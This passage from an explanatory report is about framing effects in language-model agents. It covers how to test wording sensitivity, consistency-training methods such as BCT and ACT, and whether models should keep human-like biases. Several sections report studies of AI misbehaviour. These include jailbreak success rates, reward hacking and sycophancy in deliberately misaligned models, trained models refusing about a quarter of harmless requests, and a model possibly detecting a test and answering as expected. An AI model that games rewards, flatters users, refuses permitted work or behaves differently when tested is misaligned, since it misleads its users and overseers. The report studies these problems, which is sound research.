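The operator also needs to decide beforehand how to combine the results. Chandramouli and Gernand's main comparison weighted every scenario equally in both wordings. The pooled comparison in their original plan gave some scenarios three times the weight of others and included more runs. Six of the 18 combinations with cards passed in the pooled comparison, but only two passed in the main one. GPT-4o never passed in the main comparison but passed in the pooled one with three cards and with four.

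The next step is to write wordings that differ in the ways real prompts do: which outcome comes first, whether the text describes gains or losses, whose interests it mentions, which letter each option gets, and whether the rules appear as sentences or a table. Wordings from several writers are better than twenty from one, who will tend to repeat the same phrases. Testing several scenarios is also better than testing one. Almost all the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they had cards came from a single scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Without that scenario, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points.

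Someone then has to check that the wordings are equivalent, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues used software to confirm that each pair of probabilities added up to 100%, and two people reviewed every scenario for changed facts or extra emotional cues. Lim and colleagues also inspected their pairs by hand. But one of their published examples asks whether to grant a security clearance given the applicant's "good character references", and the supposedly equivalent version asks whether to deny it given "poor character references". Because the quality of the references also changes, different answers to the two versions would not show that the framing biased the model.

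One way to catch such errors is to give each wording to a reader who hasn't seen the others and ask for the outcome in every case. For the threshold vote, the reader would fill in the four cells of the table and say what happens in a tie. If two readers fill in the table differently, there is a problem. The same questions work on the model. If it fills in the table correctly under both wordings but its vote still changes between them, misunderstanding isn't the cause.

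Each run should start in a new conversation with the same settings the agents will have in use, and the software should randomize the order of the options. If a service provides the model's probability for each answer, the operator can read it directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs, as Montero-Porras and colleagues did with defaults. They flagged any case in which the visible probabilities added up to less than 90%. This works only for agents that answer immediately. If an agent reasons first, its answer depends on reasoning that can vary from run to run, so repeated runs are necessary.

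### Why new wordings teach more than extra runs

Suppose an operator can afford 1,000 calls and wants to know how often a model chooses B across all reasonable wordings of a problem. Let k be the number of wordings, drawn at random, and n the number of runs of each. The estimate then has a variance of

W/k + R/(kn),

where W is the variance between wordings and R is the average variance between runs of one wording. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

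For example, if the average share is 50% and the true shares for different wordings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, W is 0.04 and R is 0.21.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.1 points |
| 2 | 500 | 14.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points |

With a single wording, even a million runs would leave an error of 20 points. The advantage of extra wordings disappears only if the model hardly reacts to wording, and the operator is still trying to find out whether it does. The advantage grows at a low temperature, because repeated runs of one wording mostly return the same answer.

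Each wording still needs repeated runs. With only one run of each, the operator can't tell whether two answers differ because of the wording or by chance. With 50 runs of each of 20 wordings, chance alone would give the observed shares in this example a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 21 points, the standard deviation due to wording is about √(21² − 6.5²), or 20 points.

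The average can hide the most important result, so the operator should also look at the most extreme wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand found that, without cards, paraphrasing the scenarios made the gap between gain and loss wordings vary by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Cards reduced that variation to 12 points or less in four models, but GPT-4o-mini's gap still varied by 35 to 48 points. Testing only one pair of sentences could have made that model look either moderately or extremely sensitive to framing.

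If 60 randomly drawn wordings all give acceptable results in such a test, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the wordings in the collection they were drawn from would fail. The result doesn't cover wordings outside that collection, and nobody has a list of all the ways to phrase a request. The next person to edit the template won't choose a wording at random either. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that models' responses to a default changed with the sentence introducing it, and concluded that auditing a model without the text around its decision is insufficient.

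A test result also applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so Chandramouli and Gernand recorded which dated version of each OpenAI model had answered. When the model or prompt changes, the operator should rerun the old wordings to see which results changed, and also test some new ones. A designer who keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes a familiar test may have fitted it only to the wordings in that test.

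## Training models to decide consistently across wordings

A corrected prompt helps only the agents that receive it, and the next edit can undo the correction. Developers can instead change the model's weights, which affects its answers under every template. The main method is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to two versions of a prompt. It can make models much less likely to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion. Framing effects are harder to correct, because someone has to decide which of the two answers the model should keep.

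### How the training works

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple version, known as BCT.

1. The model answers a plain question, and the software saves the answer.
2. The software adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

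The training target is the model's own saved answer, so nobody has to know the right answer. The penalty in the third step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the saved answer, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower this penalty. Suppose the saved answer to one wording of the threshold vote is A, and the model assigns A a probability of 20% under the other wording. The penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 95% would reduce it to about 0.05.

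In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added a version called activation consistency training (ACT). Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. ACT records the activations for the plain prompt and penalizes the squared distance between them and the activations for the prompt with the cue. Comparing every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the text that both prompts end with. The two wordings of the threshold vote share only their last seven words, "'A' or 'B' with no other words." The activations for those words can still reflect everything earlier in the prompt, but ACT would have little text to compare.

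Another version, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. Of the three versions, this one is closest to the problem of many agents, because the framing gap is also a difference between two rates.

### Results on suggestions and jailbreaks

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which the user suggested an answer chosen at random. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new sets of questions, this excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Control training on plain prompts alone lowered it only to 16. Across eight biases that the training had not covered, the average excess fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

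The variety of wordings mattered in training, as it does in testing. When Chua and colleagues trained with 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, the other biases fell by an average of 37%, compared with 20% when they used a single version.

BCT barely changed one of those biases, the effect of the order in which options appear. When GPT-3.5 compared two pieces of text, swapping their order changed its verdict in 51% of cases before the training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Framing poses the same difficulty, because nobody can remove the frame from "400 people will die" and leave a neutral question. Training on prompts that suggest an answer may therefore do little to reduce framing effects, although training on pairs of framings could do more.

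Irpan and colleagues tested how well models resist a user's wrong answer and jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into fulfilling requests it should refuse. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

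Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. The smaller Gemma 3 4B improved more, from 62% to 74% with BCT and 73% with ACT. BCT greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, but the model trained with it also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would fix this, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

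The evidence for BCT and ACT comes from questions with an added cue, where the same question without the cue is available as a reference. Neither paper tested framing.

### Ignoring a cue without judging it

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so a model should consider it without automatically adopting it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training teaches this. They trained two small models with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that compares attention patterns (how much weight the model gives each earlier token). All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. But on questions the models got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one, so the models had learned to discount suggestions without judging whether they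 were right.

The correction also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every training prompt put the suggestion before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Rate matching remained much more effective on the Llama model. An operator who moved the suggestion within a template could therefore lose most of the benefit of training.

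The trained Gemma model's apparent consistency came from a preference for answer D. After rate matching, it answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that favors D will resist any suggestion of A, B or C, so it does well on a test of resistance to suggestions.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned, and labeled each pair by whether the difference mattered to the task. They trained the model to respond consistently only where it didn't matter. To compare two answers fairly, one version of their method swaps the demographic words in one answer so that both concern the same person. A reward model, which scores answers, then judges both under the same prompt. They report that their methods reduced unwarranted differences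 and that the model still adapted its answers where race or gender was relevant.

The same labels would be useful for framing. A model should make the same choice in both versions of the disease problem, but it may reasonably choose differently when two wordings give it different reasons.

### Work on framings themselves

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used pairs of framings in *Framing Matters*, but did not train a model's weights on them. They collected 24,070 decisions in medicine, law, moral dilemmas and personal conflicts, and reworded them to stress certain values or short- or long-term consequences, or to describe an option more vividly. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in 28.6% of comparisons between an original and a reworded version.

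VALIGN, a correction for wording effects, alters the model's activations each time it answers. It adds a direction derived from the model's own description of its values, and it removes directions that shift when the wording becomes more vivid or stresses a different time. It also adds a system prompt telling the model to rely on its core values. The share of changed decisions fell from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B, and to 13.2% for Llama. Using VALIGN requires access to the activations, which rules out most models available only through a paid interface.

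VALIGN may have prevented some justified changes in decisions. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a rewording that stresses free expression turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate." A moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently. The vivid rewordings, by contrast, had too little effect, changing Llama's decisions no more often than ordinary paraphrases did (17.4% against 18.5%).

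Two papers train models on differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the model answers several paraphrases of a question several times each and earns a reward when an answer resembles its answers to the other paraphrases. Where the correct answer is known, the reward can also include accuracy. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead rewards answers that contain similar amounts of information. That is a weak standard for decisions, because "choose the sure program" and "choose the risky program" could earn the same score.

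None of these studies trains a model's weights on gain and loss versions of the same decision and then tests the model on new decisions. Their methods would need little adaptation to do this, but the training requires a target.

### Choosing the answer to keep

When a model is trained to ignore suggested answers, the target is its response to the same prompt without a suggestion. The threshold vote has no neutral wording to supply a target, because each wording leaves something out and emphasizes something else. Training the model on its answers to the personal-survival wording would mostly teach it to choose A, while using its answers to the group-survival wording would mostly teach it to choose B. Either approach would eliminate the framing gap if it fully succeeded, and both options have reasonable defenders.

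Training that only partly removes a bias could be worse than no training. The table applies two of Chua and colleagues' bias reductions to the vote, treating Wang and Zhang's overall shares as the votes of one large group. The 86% reduction is for the cue they trained on, and the 37% reduction is the average for other biases. Nobody knows what the reduction would be for framing.

| Share of the framing gap removed | Deaths under the group-survival wording, if training moves answers toward A | Deaths under the personal-survival wording, if training moves answers toward B |
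|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.3% |
| 37% | 44.9% | 28.2% |
| 86% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 100% | 4.3% | 0% |

Moving 37% of the way toward A leaves just under half choosing B, so all who chose B die. A developer who tracked only the framing gap would see steady improvement throughout.

The developer could take the target from a neutral prompt that states every outcome, but that prompt's layout might introduce a bias, which training would build into the weights. If the developer instead takes the majority answer across many wordings, the target depends on which wordings are included. For example, B gets 36.5% of the answers when Wang and Zhang's two prompts contribute equally, so the target is A. If three quarters of the answers come from the group-survival prompt, B gets 52.7% and becomes the target.

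A more defensible method is to decide the goal and what the agent should expect the other voters to do, then work out the answer from these. For tasks with a correct answer, such as applying a clear moderation rule, people can check the training targets. Consistency training is appealing largely because it doesn't need this checking.

Consistency training can reinforce a fault that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT and ACT cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by about 49 and 55 percentage points, respectively. But sycophancy rose by an average of 10 points with BCT and 19 with ACT, although the BCT result varied too much between runs to rule out chance. The training targets were answers from models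 that were already sycophantic, so they often contained the fault that the training was meant to remove. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

In Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in versions without assistant training but hardly changed it in versions trained as assistants. The result is therefore less alarming for finished assistants than for models still in development. However, assistant training doesn't remove framing effects, so an assistant's own answers are a poor source of training targets for correcting them.

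Training can also hide mistakes without fixing them. If the model learns to give the same wrong answer to a borderline post under two wordings, an operator who sends human reviewers only the posts that get different answers won't catch the mistake.

### Whether models should keep human-like framing effects

Lior and colleagues ask whether developers should want this kind of consistency. Developers could keep models close to human behavior, including effects such as framing, or reduce those effects to make models fairer and more consistent.

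The best reason to keep wording effects is that models sometimes stand in for people. A researcher might use agents to try out a survey before paying for respondents, and a hospital might use them to predict how patients will react to a leaflet. A model that treated "90% survive" and "10% die" alike would be a poor guide to either, because people react differently to the two phrasings. But when an agent recommends a treatment, two patients with the same odds and the same wishes should get the same advice, however those odds are worded.

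These aims conflict only if a model must share a reaction to predict it. A doctor can know that a mortality figure frightens patients without changing the treatment she recommends. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can also predict a reaction without sharing it. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wasn't told what the experiment was about, it chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings of the disease problem. When the prompt named the framing effect, it chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording.

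The model's responses are a poor match for people's, though. The gap of 62 points is nearly three times the average in Kühberger's meta-analysis of human studies. It grew to 79 points on invented scenarios and reversed when the model was given a persona. The study also couldn't rule out that the model detected a test and produced the result the experimenter seemed to expect.

Framing effects in models without this training aren't reliably human-like either. In Lior and colleagues' sentiment ratings, people and models both reacted more to positive rewording than to negative. But Ge and colleagues found that no leading model's choices between gambles correlated with people's above 0.42. Even a model that matched the average human framing effect would be a poor substitute for a population if its copies all changed their choices together, because many people choose the same way under both wordings.

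There is therefore little reason to leave framing effects in agents that make decisions, as long as the model can still predict how people will react to each wording. A developer can check this by asking the model, before and after training, what share of readers would choose each option under each wording. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may start to ignore relevant information too, and worse predictions after training would be a sign of that.

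### Treating an answer as a policy

Another approach is to train a model to treat its answer as a policy for all its copies. The model would choose its vote based on what would happen if every copy that received the prompt reasoned and answered as it does, rather than on which vote is best for one agent.

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to think and behave, Anthropic points out that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. This exercise mainly helps with requests that could come from either well-meaning or malicious people. It varies the sender but not the message, so it wouldn't necessarily lead a model to notice that a different wording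 would have changed its answer.

The constitution states an aim, but only an experiment can show whether training on the constitution changes behavior. Wang and Zhang describe their study as observational, so it can't show this. Their Claude models had a larger framing gap than the average for all models, but the combined figure doesn't separate the Claude models by how Anthropic trained them. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that a model had failed to consider its copies, because a group of copies survives whichever option they all choose.

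The same is true of training that rewards good group outcomes. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 answers from one model to one prompt, counts them as a vote, and rewards the model according to how many voters survive. If the model starts at 4.3% for B, each vote that moves to A saves a life, so training pushes B toward zero. If it starts at 68.8%, everyone already survives, so training has nothing to correct. Once the lower figure reaches zero, nobody dies under either prompt, but the framing gap has grown from 64.5 points to 68.8.

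The result changes if the developer mixes the wordings within each group. With 500 agents reading each prompt, B starts at 36.5% and loses. Each switch to A saves a life whichever prompt the agent read, so training pushes the model toward A under both prompts, which also closes the gap between them. If 750 of the 1,000 agents read the group-survival wording, B starts at 52.7% and usually wins, and training raises its share until a loss becomes very unlikely. The developer still determines the answer, but by choosing the mixture of prompts instead of a saved target.

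A developer could test whether a model has learned to treat its answer as a policy by training one version with this guidance and one without. The developer would then ask each version to vote, telling it that the other voters are copies reading the same prompt, copies reading different prompts, or people. The votes of the version trained with the guidance should differ more across these cases, especially between copies that share its prompt and copies that don't.
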